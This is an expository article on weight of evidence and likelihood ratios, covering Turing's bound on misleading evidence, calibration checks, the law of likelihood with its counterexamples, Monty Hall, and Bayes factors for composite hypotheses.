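### A limit on strong misleading evidence

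Turing's theorem also limits how often an experiment can strongly favour the false hypothesis. Let p be the probability, given the truth, that the factor for the false hypothesis is k or more. Such outcomes contribute at least k × p to the average factor, and no outcome contributes a negative amount. Since the average is at most 1, k × p is at most 1, and so

p ≤ 1/k

The bound is a case of Markov's inequality, a general result about quantities that cannot be negative. Good learned of it in 1949 from G. C. Wall, though he thought it was probably already in Abraham Wald's book on sequential analysis. Whichever hypothesis is true, the chance that an experiment favours the other by at least 10 db is at most 1 in 10. The chance is at most 1 in 100 for at least 20 db, and at most 1 in 1,000 for at least 30 db.

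The malaria test comes close to the limit. For people without malaria, the probability of a factor of 91 in favour of malaria is 0.010, and the limit is 1/91, or 0.011. The probability is usually much further below the limit. In ten throws of a fair die, a factor of at least 10 in favour of loading requires at least five sixes. The probability of that is 0.015, while the limit is 0.1.

The bound does not depend on initial probabilities, so even someone who thinks hypotheses have no probabilities can accept it. It partly answers the worry that an investigator who relies on likelihood ratios without fixing an error rate in advance has no protection against error. The proof above covers a single experiment of fixed size, but the same limit holds for an investigator who keeps checking the data and may stop at any time. The bound is the same on either scale, so it supports using the likelihood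 ratio but gives no particular reason to take its logarithm.

The bound 1/k applies to cases where the hypothesis is false, so it is not the probability that a favoured hypothesis is false. In the malaria example, it limits the share of patients without malaria who test positive, which is 1% at every clinic. At a clinic where only 1% of patients have malaria, the bound still holds even though slightly more than half of all positive results are misleading.

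The statistician Richard Royall proposed choosing a threshold k, such as 8, 20 or 32, and treating a likelihood ratio between 1/k and k as weak evidence. An experiment can then go wrong by producing weak evidence, or by producing strong evidence for the false hypothesis. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* (Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues, 2019) shows that the probability of the second error first rises with the sample size and then falls towards zero. With a threshold of 8 and a fair die, it is 0.5% for 3 throws, 2.8% for 19 and 0.6% for 100. It starts low because a few throws can rarely produce strong evidence for either hypothesis. In a significance test at the 5% level, by contrast, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis stays near 5% however large the sample.

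### The weight of a reported weight

Suppose that an assistant throws the die many times and reports only the total weight of evidence, x. The report is itself an observation, and its weight of evidence is also x. To see why, use natural logarithms and consider all the outcomes that would produce a weight of x for H against H′. Each of them is eˣ times as probable given H as given H′. Their total probability must therefore also be eˣ times as great given H, so

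P(weight is x|H) = eˣ × P(weight is x|H′)

The logarithm of the ratio is again x, so we lose nothing relevant to the choice between H and H′ if we know only the weight and not the record of throws.

This equation ties the two distributions together. If we know how often each weight occurs when H is true, we can calculate how often it occurs when H′ is true. Turing applied this to a weight that has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² when H is true. The density at x is then proportional to the exponential of −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). To get the density when H′ is true, we multiply by e⁻ˣ, which subtracts x from the exponent. Completing the square gives

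−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − x = −(x − μ + σ²)²/(2σ²) + (σ²/2 − μ)

The first term on the right belongs to another normal distribution, with mean μ − σ² and the same variance. The last term multiplies the whole distribution by a constant. Since probabilities must add up to 1, that constant must be 1, so σ²/2 − μ is zero and

σ² = 2μ

In natural-log units, the log-likelihood ratio has mean μ and variance 2μ when H is true, and its mean is −μ when H′ is true. If μ and the standard deviation are both measured in decibans, the standard deviation is about 3√μ.

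Good pointed out that this spread is much larger than one might guess. If an experiment has an expected weight of 16 db for the truth, a factor of 40, the standard deviation is about 12 db. The weight then has about one chance in six of exceeding 28 db, and the same chance of falling below 4 db, a factor of only 2.5. By the same calculation, the evidence favours the false hypothesis about one time in eleven. Strong misleading evidence is still rare. Good put the chance of a factor above 100 against the truth at 1 in 740, well within the limit of 1 in 100.

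Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, found a similar spread in a simulation of a spectral line, a peak in the light from some source. The two hypotheses were that the peak had a Gaussian shape and that it had a Lorentzian shape. The first set of simulated data favoured the Lorentzian by a factor of 335, which was surprising because the two best-fitting curves looked similar. In 1,000 repetitions, the evidence ranged from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive" on a standard scale. The average weight corresponded to a factor of about 33, and fewer than 40% of the runs with a Lorentzian line reached the decisive level of 100.

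The normal distribution is an approximation that works best when the evidence consists of many small independent pieces. For a hundred throws of a fair die, the expected weight is 30.6 db. Turing's formula then gives a standard deviation of 16.3 db, while the exact value is 14.8 db. The two differ because each throw can produce only two weights, and one of them, the 3 db for a six, is not very small. Good warned that when the distribution is normal only near its mean, the risk of false alarms can be even more disturbing than the formula suggests.

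### Calibration

If two hypotheses are simple and their likelihoods are correct, a report that the weight of evidence is w is itself evidence of weight w. A computer program may calculate likelihoods from a statistical model that does not describe the data correctly, so this equality can be used to test the program.

In speaker recognition, for example, a program compares two recordings and reports a log-likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the same person is speaking in both. Suppose it reports 20 db for 5% of pairs with the same speaker and for 0.5% of pairs with different speakers. Such a report is ten times as common when the speaker is the same, so its real weight is only 10 db and the program has overstated the evidence. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) define good calibration as agreement between reported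 ratios and these observed ones, which they summarise as "the LR of the LR is the LR".

They also used Turing's variance result to correct a program's scores. Their method scales and shifts the scores to fit two normal distributions whose means are equal in size but opposite in sign, and whose variance is twice that size. They tested it on about ten million comparisons. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.375, compared with 0.376 for a standard method and 0.370 for the best possible calibration. They do not recommend the method for scores that are far from normally distributed.

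*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* extends this approach to three or more hypotheses. With n hypotheses, the evidence is a list of n − 1 numbers instead of a single weight, and updating still means adding it to a similar list for the initial probabilities. The list is calibrated if the evidence from observing the list itself is the same list. The paper also proves a version of Turing's result for normal distributions that applies to such lists, and uses calibration as a design goal for a classifier.

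A perfectly calibrated program can still be uninformative. For example, a program that always reports 0 db is perfectly calibrated, because that report is equally common under both hypotheses, but the report never favours either one.

Physicists and statisticians use the same results to check computer calculations of Bayes factors. Barsode (2026), in *B-B plot*, simulates data under each of two hypotheses about gravitational waves and calculates a Bayes factor for every simulated signal. A factor of 10 should occur ten times as often under the first hypothesis as under the second, a factor of 3 three times as often, and so on. Barsode warns that a calculation can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, a program that used only the first throw of the die would pass.

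Good had suggested a simpler check, seeing whether the average factor for the false hypothesis is 1. The skew makes this difficult in a simulation. For one throw of a fair die, the average of the squared factor for loading is 1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 16/25, or 1.2. For a hundred throws it is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, so the factor, whose mean is 1, has a standard deviation of about 9,100. Even the average of 10,000 simulated runs would have a standard error of about 91.

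Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, shows that the variance can even be infinite. The paper proposes using the square root of the factor. If f is the factor for H′, the average of √f when H is true equals the average of 1/√f when H′ is true, an identity Good had already listed. Both quantities always have a variance below 1, so a simulation can estimate their averages reliably.

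Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, find that Good's check misses many errors that other methods detect, and that its recent implementation does not control how often it gives a wrong verdict. A program that reports a Bayes factor of 1 whatever the data would pass the check.

### When neither hypothesis is true

These guarantees all assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, the hypotheses give an event a probability of 0.75 or 0.50, but its real probability is 0.65. The weight averages 0.09 db per observation in favour of 0.75. In general, the average weight favours whichever hypothesis has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and with enough data the total weight almost always does too. Dennis and colleagues regard this as an important advantage over significance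 tests. In the same example, a test of 0.75 against 0.50 at the nominal 5% level becomes almost certain to reject 0.75, the better hypothesis, as the sample grows.

Turing's theorem no longer holds, however, so neither does the limit of 1/k. The average factor for 0.50 against 0.75 is 0.65 × 2/3 + 0.35 × 2, or about 1.13, after one observation, and it grows with each further one. After a hundred observations, there is about a 17% chance that the data will favour 0.50, the worse hypothesis, by a factor of 20 or more. If 0.75 were exactly right, that chance could not exceed 5%.

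A large weight can also result when both hypotheses are badly wrong. If the hypotheses are a fair die and a loaded die that shows a six one time in three, but the actual die shows a six half the time, each throw gives an average of 1.0 db in favour of the loaded die. This is almost three times the average when the loaded-die hypothesis is true.

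## Is comparing two hypotheses enough to say that one is confirmed?

Someone picks one of three urns at random and draws a red ball from it. Red balls make up 20% of urn 1, 10% of urn 2 and 90% of urn 3. A red ball is twice as probable from urn 1 as from urn 2, so the draw favours urn 1 over urn 2 by 3.0 db. But the draw makes urn 1 less probable than before, because a red ball is much more probable from urn 3.

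| Hypothesis | Probability of a red ball | Probability before the draw | Probability after the draw | Weight of evidence against the hypothesis's denial (db) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁: urn 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −4.0 |
| H₂: urn 2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | −7.4 |
| H₃: urn 3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.75 | +7.8 |

In Good's notation, W(H₁/H₂:E) is +3.0 db and W(H₁:E) is −4.0 db, so E favours H₁ over H₂ but does not confirm H₁. If someone reports 3 db of evidence for urn 1 without naming the rival hypothesis, the listener may think that E confirms H₁.

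The outright weight always lies between the weights against the individual rivals. P(E|not-H₁) is an average of the likelihoods of urns 2 and 3, weighted by their prior probabilities, so W(H₁:E) falls between +3.0 db, the weight against urn 2, and −6.5 db, the weight against urn 3. If urn 2 had been more than seven times as probable as urn 3 at the start, the average would have been below 0.2 and the red ball would have confirmed urn 1. But if E favours a hypothesis over every one of its rivals, E confirms it outright, however probable each rival is.

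In everyday reasoning, too, evidence can favour one hypothesis over another without confirming it. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* gives the example of someone whose car keys are missing. They may have misplaced the keys, a relative may have borrowed them, or a thief may have taken them. They look out of the window and see the car. The car was certain to be there if the keys were misplaced, had a 1/4 chance of being there if a relative had borrowed them, and was very unlikely to be there if a thief had taken them. Suppose that the initial probabilities were 0.4 for misplacement, 0.4 for borrowing and 0.2 for theft, and that a thief would have left the car 2% of the time. Seeing the car then favours borrowing over theft by 11.0 db, but lowers the probability of borrowing from 0.40 to 0.20.

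In a criminal trial, whether a finding supports the charge can depend on the rival hypothesis. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, consider a defendant charged with murder. The defence may say that the defendant did not do it, or that the killing was self-defence. Suppose that the defendant's blood is on the victim's clothes, and that the probability of this is 0.5 if the defendant killed the victim for any reason and 0.001 if someone else did. The blood favours murder over a killing by someone else by 27 db, but it does not favour murder over self-defence. When the defence states no hypothesis, Taroni and colleagues take its hypothesis to be that the charge is false. The weight then depends on how probable self-defence is. If self-defence makes up a tenth of the probability that the charge is false, the blood favours murder over the denial of the charge by 9.9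 db.

### The law of likelihood

Some philosophers and statisticians, called likelihoodists, think that evidence is always comparative and that we can assess it without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. They accept the law of likelihood, which holds that E favours H₁ over H₂ exactly when P(E|H₁) is greater than P(E|H₂). They usually measure how strongly E favours H₁ by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law in 1965. In 1972 the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards built a method of statistical inference on likelihoods, using the natural logarithm of the ratio to measure support. Richard Royall defended a similar approach in 1997, and Elliott Sober has applied the law to evolutionary biology.

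One reason for treating evidence as comparative is that a low likelihood means little by itself. A fair die gives any particular sequence of ten throws a probability of about 1 in 60 million. If such a low probability were enough to count against the die being fair, every possible sequence would count against it. Likelihoodists hold that a sequence counts against the die being fair only relative to another hypothesis that makes the sequence more probable. A *Critical Notice* of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* attributes to him the general view that we can meaningfully test a theory only against one or more rivals.

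Another reason is that the denial of a theory often makes no definite prediction. According to *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, Sober sees both Darwin's case for common ancestry and Arthur Eddington's case for general relativity as applications of the law. During a 1919 eclipse, Eddington's expeditions measured how far the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicted about 1.75 seconds of arc, and a calculation from Newton's theory gave half as much. Given the accuracy of the instruments, each prediction assigns a probability to the measurements. The hypothesis that general relativity is false assigns no definite probability, because it covers Newton's theory and every other alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Its likelihood depends on how probable each alternative is. A likelihoodist can say that the eclipse favoured Einstein over Newton without assigning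 probabilities to all these alternatives.

Likelihoodists also claim that the law makes evidence objective, since it does not use anyone's initial opinion of the hypotheses. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* points out that likelihoods and initial probabilities differ less sharply in objectivity than this suggests. People sometimes disagree about likelihoods, and sometimes agree about initial probabilities because historical data provide them. Doctors at a clinic may know from their records how common malaria is among their patients, yet disagree about how probable an unusual symptom is in someone who has it.

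Bayesians can accept the law of likelihood too, at least for hypotheses that exclude each other. Skillful Reasoning interprets "E favours H₁ over H₂" to mean that the ratio P(H₁)/P(H₂) should rise when we learn E. Garbolino similarly describes the Bayes factor for two hypotheses that exclude each other, but do not cover every possibility, as the relative support that the evidence gives them. If H₂ is the denial of H₁, the law agrees with the usual Bayesian definition of outright confirmation, so outright confirmation is a special case of comparison. Likelihoodists object that this special case often requires a likelihood that nobody can supply.

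### The spade and the black card

In *Favoring, Likelihoodism, and Bayesianism*, Fitelson describes favouring as a relation between evidence and two hypotheses. He has a simple counterexample to the law. Someone draws a card from a standard deck and tells us that it is a spade. The probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black, so the law implies that the evidence favours the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of 2. But the evidence proves that the card is black, while the probability that it is the ace of spades is only 1/13. It seems absurd that evidence favours a hypothesis that is probably false over one that it proves.

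The calculation is correct, but the interpretation fails. Even when both hypotheses can be true, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the ratio of their probabilities changes. Before we learn the suit, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1/52 to 1/2, or 1/26. Afterwards it is 1/13 to 1, so it has doubled, which matches the likelihood ratio. When two hypotheses exclude each other, a rise in this ratio means that the evidence has shifted probability from one to the other, if we set aside any further hypotheses. The ace of spades and "black" don't compete for probability, because any probability the ace of spades gains also counts towards "black".

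The usual reply is that the law applies only to mutually exclusive hypotheses. Skillful Reasoning includes this condition in its statement of the law, but notes that some philosophers defend the law without it. Good's definition of W(H/H′:E) also requires it, because P(E|H′) can replace P(E|not-H) only if H and H′ cannot both be true.

The card shows what happens when they can. Good's definition assumes that H₁ or H₂ is true, which here means that the card is black. If it is then not the ace of spades, it is one of the 25 other black cards, of which 12 are spades. The factor in favour of the ace of spades is therefore

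1 ÷ (12/25) = 25/12

This is about 2.08, or 3.2 db, whereas dividing the two likelihoods gives a factor of 2. Swapping the hypotheses causes a worse problem. If we assume the card is black, the denial of "black" has probability zero, so the weight of evidence for "black" is undefined, when it should be −3.2 db.

The paradox disappears once we replace "black" with a hypothesis that excludes the ace of spades. Learning that the card is a spade favours the ace of spades over "some other black card" by 3.2 db, because it rules out all 13 clubs. It favours "black" over "red" by an infinite amount.

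Requiring the two hypotheses to be mutually exclusive is rarely a problem in practice, because we can usually remove the overlap. Suppose a statistician wants to compare "the die has a probability of exactly 1/6 of showing a six" with "the die has some fixed probability of showing a six". The second hypothesis includes the first. But if the statistician spreads the second hypothesis's probability smoothly over all values from 0 to 1, the single value 1/6 has probability zero. Removing it makes the hypotheses exclusive without changing the second hypothesis's average likelihood.

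The restriction has not ended the wider dispute. In *Reply to Bandyopadhyay, Taper, and Brittan*, Howson argues that a simple counterexample is fatal to likelihoodism. Bandyopadhyay, Taper and Brittan had already answered that the counterexample confuses evidence with confirmation. Separating the two protects a comparative measure from objections about how probable a hypothesis is or how much its probability has risen. However, finding out whether the probability has risen at all then requires more than the comparison.

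### When exclusive hypotheses still give different rankings

Even if two hypotheses exclude each other, the one favoured by the law of likelihood may receive less outright confirmation than the other. Suppose that a patient has a rare disease with probability 0.01, a common disease with probability 0.50, and neither with probability 0.49. A symptom appears in 90% of people with the rare disease, 80% of those with the common one, and 10% of those with neither.

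| Diagnosis | Probability before the symptom | Probability after it | Weight of evidence against its denial (db) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.01 | 0.02 | +3.0 |
| Common disease | 0.50 | 0.87 | +8.4 |

The symptom favours the rare disease over the common one by 0.5 db, because it is slightly more probable given the rare disease (0.9) than given the common one (0.8). But it confirms the common disease much more strongly than the rare one, because its probability is only 0.12 in a patient without the common disease, compared with 0.45 in a patient without the rare disease, who may well have the common one.

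This leaves the likelihoodist with an awkward choice. They can say that E favours H₁ over H₂ when it confirms H₁ more than it confirms H₂. The law of likelihood then implies the same ranking as the probability-ratio measure, which few philosophers accept and which uses the initial probabilities that likelihoodists want to avoid. Or they can treat favouring as a separate relation that does not compare degrees of confirmation. This is consistent and suits the view that evidence is always comparative, but they can then no longer say which diagnosis the symptom has confirmed more.

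*Contrastive Confirmation* (Chandler, 2013) compares four probabilistic accounts of how evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and concludes that the law of likelihood is the best. Good's definition gives this conclusion some independent support. Under that definition, E favours H₁ over H₂ when E would confirm H₁ if we knew that one of the two was true. For exclusive hypotheses, this happens exactly when P(E|H₁) is greater than P(E|H₂). If we knew that the patient had one of the two diseases, the symptom would raise the probability of the rare one slightly, from 0.0196 to 0.0220. The law therefore correctly identifies which disease the symptom favours, though the doctor may be asking a different question.

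A more cautious principle applies to outright confirmation. The weak law of likelihood, a name that Fitelson credits to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayes's theorem, adds a condition about the denials. E supports H₁ more than H₂ if

- P(E|H₁) is greater than P(E|H₂), and
- P(E|not-H₁) is less than P(E|not-H₂).

The weight of evidence, the difference measure and the probability ratio all obey the weak law. In the urn example, both conditions hold for urn 1 compared with urn 2, since the probability of a red ball is 0.50 if the urn is not urn 1 and 0.55 if it is not urn 2. The red ball therefore supports urn 1 more than urn 2, but only in the sense that it counts less strongly against urn 1. In the spade example, the second condition fails, because the probability of a spade is 12/51 if the card is not the ace of spades and zero if it is not black. The second condition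 also fails for the two diseases. The weak law doesn't apply to either of these examples, so neither is a counterexample.

Taroni and colleagues list the same principle among their requirements for a measure of evidence, and illustrate it with a DNA match and two hypotheses. The first is that a suspect is the source of a stain, and the second is that the suspect touched an object. If the match is more probable when the first hypothesis is true than when the second is true, and less probable when the first is false than when the second is false, then it must support the first more. The principle applies even though both hypotheses may be true, because it compares each with its own denial.

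The disadvantage of the weak law for likelihoodists is that it requires the likelihoods of the hypotheses' denials. Its extra condition makes no difference when H₁ and H₂ have the same initial probability. Since the probability of E is fixed, if H₁ has a higher likelihood than H₂, the denial of H₁ must then have a lower likelihood than the denial of H₂. The law and the weight of evidence can therefore give different answers about which hypothesis E supports more only when the initial probabilities are unequal.

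### The Monty Hall problem

Fitelson also brought the Monty Hall problem into this debate. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. This time he opens door 3 and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2.

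Let E be the fact that the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, so E has probability 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so E has probability 1. If the car is behind door 3, E is impossible. The evidence therefore favours door 2 over door 1 by a factor of 2, or 3.0 db. Since the car was equally likely to be behind either of these doors at the start, it is now twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, and the contestant should switch.

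But E leaves the probability of door 1 at 1/3. If the car is not behind door 1, it is equally likely to be behind door 2 or door 3, so the average probability of E in that case is also 1/2, and W(H₁:E) is zero. The weight of evidence for door 2 against its denial is 6.0 db, which raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3. The comparison counts against door 1 only because door 2 has become more probable.

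The common belief that switching makes no difference would be correct if the contestant had learned only that the car is not behind door 3, for example from a stagehand who had been asked about that door. This fact is certain whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so it favours neither hypothesis over the other. It still confirms both outright by 3.0 db, raising each probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

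In the Monty Hall problem, suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Whether this confirms that the car is behind door 1 depends on the host's habits, but it never favours door 1 over door 2. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The Bayes factor for door 2 over door 1 is 1/q, which is never less than 1, so switching never reduces the contestant's chance of winning. The factor for door 1 against its denial is 2q, which can be above or below 1. If the host strongly prefers door 3, with q at 0.9, seeing him open it confirms door 1 by 2.6 db and raises its probability from 1/3 to 0.47. It still favours door 2 over door 1 by 0.5 db, because the probability of door 2 rises from 1/3 to 0.53.

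The contestant needs only the comparison, because only doors 1 and 2 remain and they started with equal probabilities. Someone who wants to know whether the host has given any sign that the original choice was right needs the outright weight.

### Lavine and Schervish's objection

A hypothesis cannot be more probable than one it entails. For example, a card cannot be more likely to be the ace of spades than to be black. The statistician Mark Schervish argued in 1996 that measures of support should meet a similar condition: if H entails H′, any data should support H′ at least as much as they support H. He showed that P-values, which are used in significance tests, violate this condition. In 1999, Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors* that Bayes factors violate it too.

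The statistician Peter Bacchetti illustrates the violation with an example in CTSpedia's *Schervish coherence criterion*. There are three possible states, A, B and C, with initial probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An observation x is certain in states A and C and impossible in state B. Let H be "A" and H′ be "A or B", so that H entails H′.

| Hypothesis | Probability before x | Probability after x | Weight of evidence against its denial (db) |
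|---|---|---|---|
| H: A | 0.25 | 0.33 | +1.8 |
| H′: A or B | 0.50 | 0.33 | −3.0 |

The observation counts in favour of A and against "A or B". The example of the butler and the cook showed that adding an alternative to a hypothesis can reduce the weight of evidence for it, and here adding B changes that weight from positive to negative.

Bacchetti concludes that Schervish's condition is at fault. The observation raises the probability of A and lowers the probability of "A or B", because it rules out B. Any measure that is positive when evidence raises a probability and negative when evidence lowers it therefore violates the condition. Such measures include the difference measure, the probability ratio and the weight of evidence. The final probability of H′ is still at least as high as that of H, as logic requires. The condition is correct for firmness, but Lavine and Schervish apply it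 to a measure of incremental confirmation.

In the same discussion, the biostatistician Jeffrey Welge tries to avoid the conflict by comparing H with H′ directly. He argues that x is neutral between them, since it rules out B and leaves both hypotheses equivalent to A. Bacchetti answers that the likelihood ratio is 2, because x has a probability of 1 given A and 1/2 given "A or B". Welge changes the probability of x in state B from zero to 0.01 and finds the resulting ratio of nearly 2 just as troubling. But comparing H with H′ repeats the mistake of the ace and the black card. Both hypotheses can be true, so their likelihood ratio does not measure support for one against the other. The mutually exclusive hypotheses are A and B, and x favours A over B infinitely in Bacchetti's example and by 20 db in Welge's version.

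The objection does show that the weight of evidence is unsuitable as a rule for accepting hypotheses. Someone who accepted every hypothesis with a positive weight and rejected every hypothesis with a negative one would, after observing x, accept A and reject "A or B", which is a contradiction. Statisticians who test several hypotheses at once rule this out by requiring that anyone who rejects a hypothesis also reject whatever entails it. In a reply recorded on CTSpedia, Bacchetti says that this rule follows from the final probabilities and so should not be extended to support. Anyone deciding whether to accept or reject a hypothesis must therefore consider the initial probabilities, not just the sign of the weight.

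### Extensions to several hypotheses

Halpern and Pucella regard the restriction to two hypotheses as a problem with the log-likelihood ratio, and adopt a generalisation that Glenn Shafer proposed in 1982. It requires a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The weight that an observation gives to a hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses on the list:

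w(E, H) = P(E|H) / [P(E|H₁) + P(E|H₂) + … + P(E|Hₙ)]

With the three urns, the sum is 1.2, so a red ball gives weights of 0.17 to urn 1, 0.08 to urn 2 and 0.75 to urn 3. These equal the final probabilities in the first table only because the urns were equally probable at the start. For other initial probabilities, we multiply each weight by the initial probability of its hypothesis and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem. When there are only two hypotheses, the weight ranks evidence in the same order as the log-likelihood ratio.

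The generalisation does not require initial probabilities, but it loses several features of Good's measure. It has no sign, so it does not show whether evidence confirms a hypothesis outright. Urn 1's weight is 0.17 whether urn 2 was as probable as urn 3 or ten times as probable, but the red ball counts against urn 1 in the first case and in its favour in the second. We also have to multiply and rescale the weights for successive draws instead of adding them.

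The weight also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If we add a fourth urn with the same contents as urn 3, the sum rises to 2.1 and the weight for urn 1 falls from 0.17 to 0.10, although nothing about urn 1 has changed. The ratio between the weights for urns 1 and 2 is still 2, so the comparison between them is unaffected.

Combined hypotheses cause further difficulty. In an earlier version of their paper, Halpern and Pucella defined the weight for a set of hypotheses as the sum of the individual weights, but in the later version they say that this is not generally correct. In the urn example, adding the weights gives 0.25 for "urn 1 or urn 2" and 0.75 for urn 3. If we treat these as two hypotheses with initial probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, multiplying and rescaling gives "urn 1 or urn 2" a final probability of 0.40, but the correct answer is 0.25. The likelihood of "urn 1 or urn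 2" is the average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15, which gives it a weight of 0.15/1.05, or 0.14, against urn 3. That weight leads to the correct probability, but calculating it requires the relative probabilities of urns 1 and 2.

Shafer's original version divides each likelihood by the largest one instead of by the sum. The weights for the three urns are then 0.22, 0.11 and 1, and a combined hypothesis gets the weight of its best-supported member. This version satisfies Schervish's condition, since adding alternatives to a hypothesis can never lower its weight. But it gives the maximum weight of 1 to "urn 1, urn 2 or urn 3", which was certain from the start, so no draw could confirm it. Halpern and Pucella prefer dividing by the sum because they think it gives more intuitive results when combining several pieces of evidence.

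Good himself suggested keeping the two-hypothesis measure and applying it to every pair of hypotheses, which he compared to a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else. A red ball favours urn 1 over urn 2 by 3.0 db, urn 3 over urn 1 by 6.5 db, and urn 3 over urn 2 by 9.5 db. The weight of evidence for urn 3 over urn 2 must equal the sum of the other two, so the weights cannot form a cycle, as chess results can when Ann beats Ben, Ben beats Carol and Carol beats Ann.

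This method preserves the sign and the additivity of Good's measure, and for simple hypotheses it needs no initial probabilities. However, it doesn't give a single number for each hypothesis. To find out whether the red ball confirms urn 1 outright, we still have to say how probable urns 2 and 3 are relative to each other.

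## Where do the two probabilities come from?

Two people can agree on a weight of evidence while disagreeing about how probable the hypotheses are. This is the main argument that the measure is objective, but it requires them to agree on the two likelihoods. Such agreement is easy with dice, urns and packs of cards, but critics suspect that it is not easy in other cases.

Some scientific hypotheses do resemble the dice. If both parents carry one copy of a gene variant A and one of a variant a, Mendel's theory says their child has a probability of 1/2 of having the same combination. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, quotes Elliott Sober's point that this figure has whatever authority Mendel's theory has, and is not just "an autobiographical comment" by the geneticist who states it.

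Even a simple hypothesis rarely determines a likelihood without further assumptions. A hypothesis about how a die is loaded gives a definite probability to the results of ten throws only if we assume the throws are independent. To get the probability of a measurement from a prediction about starlight, we need to know how accurate the telescope is. According to the *Critical Notice* of Sober's book, he holds that all methods of scientific inference presuppose empirical assumptions of this kind. Costa's *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) treats a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model to be compared with others.

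Norton (2009), in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, makes the broader objection that although a high likelihood ratio raises the probability of H, probability theory does not supply that ratio. We have to assume that E is much more probable if H is true than if it is false, and that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The objection has little force when both hypotheses are simple, because the ratio then follows from what they state. But simple hypotheses are seldom exactly true. For example, no real coin has a probability of heads of exactly 0.5. In the discussion of Good's 1985 survey, Herman Rubin observed that a hypothesis that is too specific must be false, though a broad enough one can be true.

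### The weighted-average theorem

Suppose that H′ is composite and covers the simple hypotheses H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ, no two of which can both be true. Let wᵢ be P(Hᵢ|H′), the probability of each member if H′ is true. These prior weights add up to 1. The probability that E and H′ are both true is the sum of the probabilities that E and each member are both true. Dividing that sum by P(H′) gives

P(E|H′) = w₁P(E|H₁) + w₂P(E|H₂) + … + wₙP(E|Hₙ)

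Now let H be a simple rival, and let Fᵢ be the factor P(E|Hᵢ)/P(E|H) in favour of each member. Dividing both sides by P(E|H) gives

P(E|H′)/P(E|H) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

The Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis is a weighted average of the factors for its members. If the members form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. Turing noticed a special case during the Second World War, and Good called the generalisation straightforward.

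The prior weights are probabilities of hypotheses, so they bring back the kind of opinion that using the likelihood ratio seemed to avoid. But an average always lies between its smallest and largest terms, so the individual factors limit how much those opinions can change the result.

### Sixty-one heads in a hundred tosses

Good's survey mentions a coin that lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses. Let H be the hypothesis that the coin is fair and H′ the hypothesis that it is biased by some unknown amount. If the probability of heads is p, the factor in favour of that bias is

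(2p)⁶¹ × (2 − 2p)³⁹

The largest value, at p = 0.61, is about 11.5. The factor for H′ as a whole depends on the prior weights. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable, then every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so the probability of 61 heads under H′ is 1/101, or 0.0099. For a fair coin, it is 0.0071. The factor is therefore about 1.4, which is very weak evidence for H′.

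| Assumption about p if the coin is biased | Factor against fairness | Weight of evidence (db) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.61 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Either 0.4 or 0.6, equally probable | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Widening the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.35–0.65 increases the factor slightly, because the new values include some close to 0.61. Widening it further adds mostly values that fit badly, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which lowers the average.

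The second row also shows that we must average the factors rather than their logarithms. The factor is 11.2 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.0015 for a bias of 0.4, and their average is 5.6. In decibans (db), the two factors are +10.5 and −28.2. Averaging these gives −8.9, which would wrongly imply that the tosses are evidence that the coin is fair.

Costa regards this averaging as a virtue because it penalises a theory that fits the data only after someone has adjusted its parameters. A hypothesis that allows almost any result has to spread its probability over many of them, leaving little for the one that occurs. But the size of the penalty depends on the prior weights, and the result of the 100 tosses does not determine what those should have been.

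### Parameters without natural limits

A probability cannot lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but many quantities have no such limits. Suppose that a watch gains 2.5 seconds in a day, measured with a standard error of 1 second. H is the hypothesis that its true rate of gain is zero, and H′ is that it gains or loses at some other constant rate. The best-fitting rate, 2.5 seconds a day, gives a factor of 22.8 against H, or 13.6 db. If we instead treat all rates within a certain range as equally probable, the weight of evidence against H is

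- +4.6 db for a range of ±10 seconds a day,
- −5.4 db for ±100 seconds, and
- −15.4 db for ±1,000 seconds.

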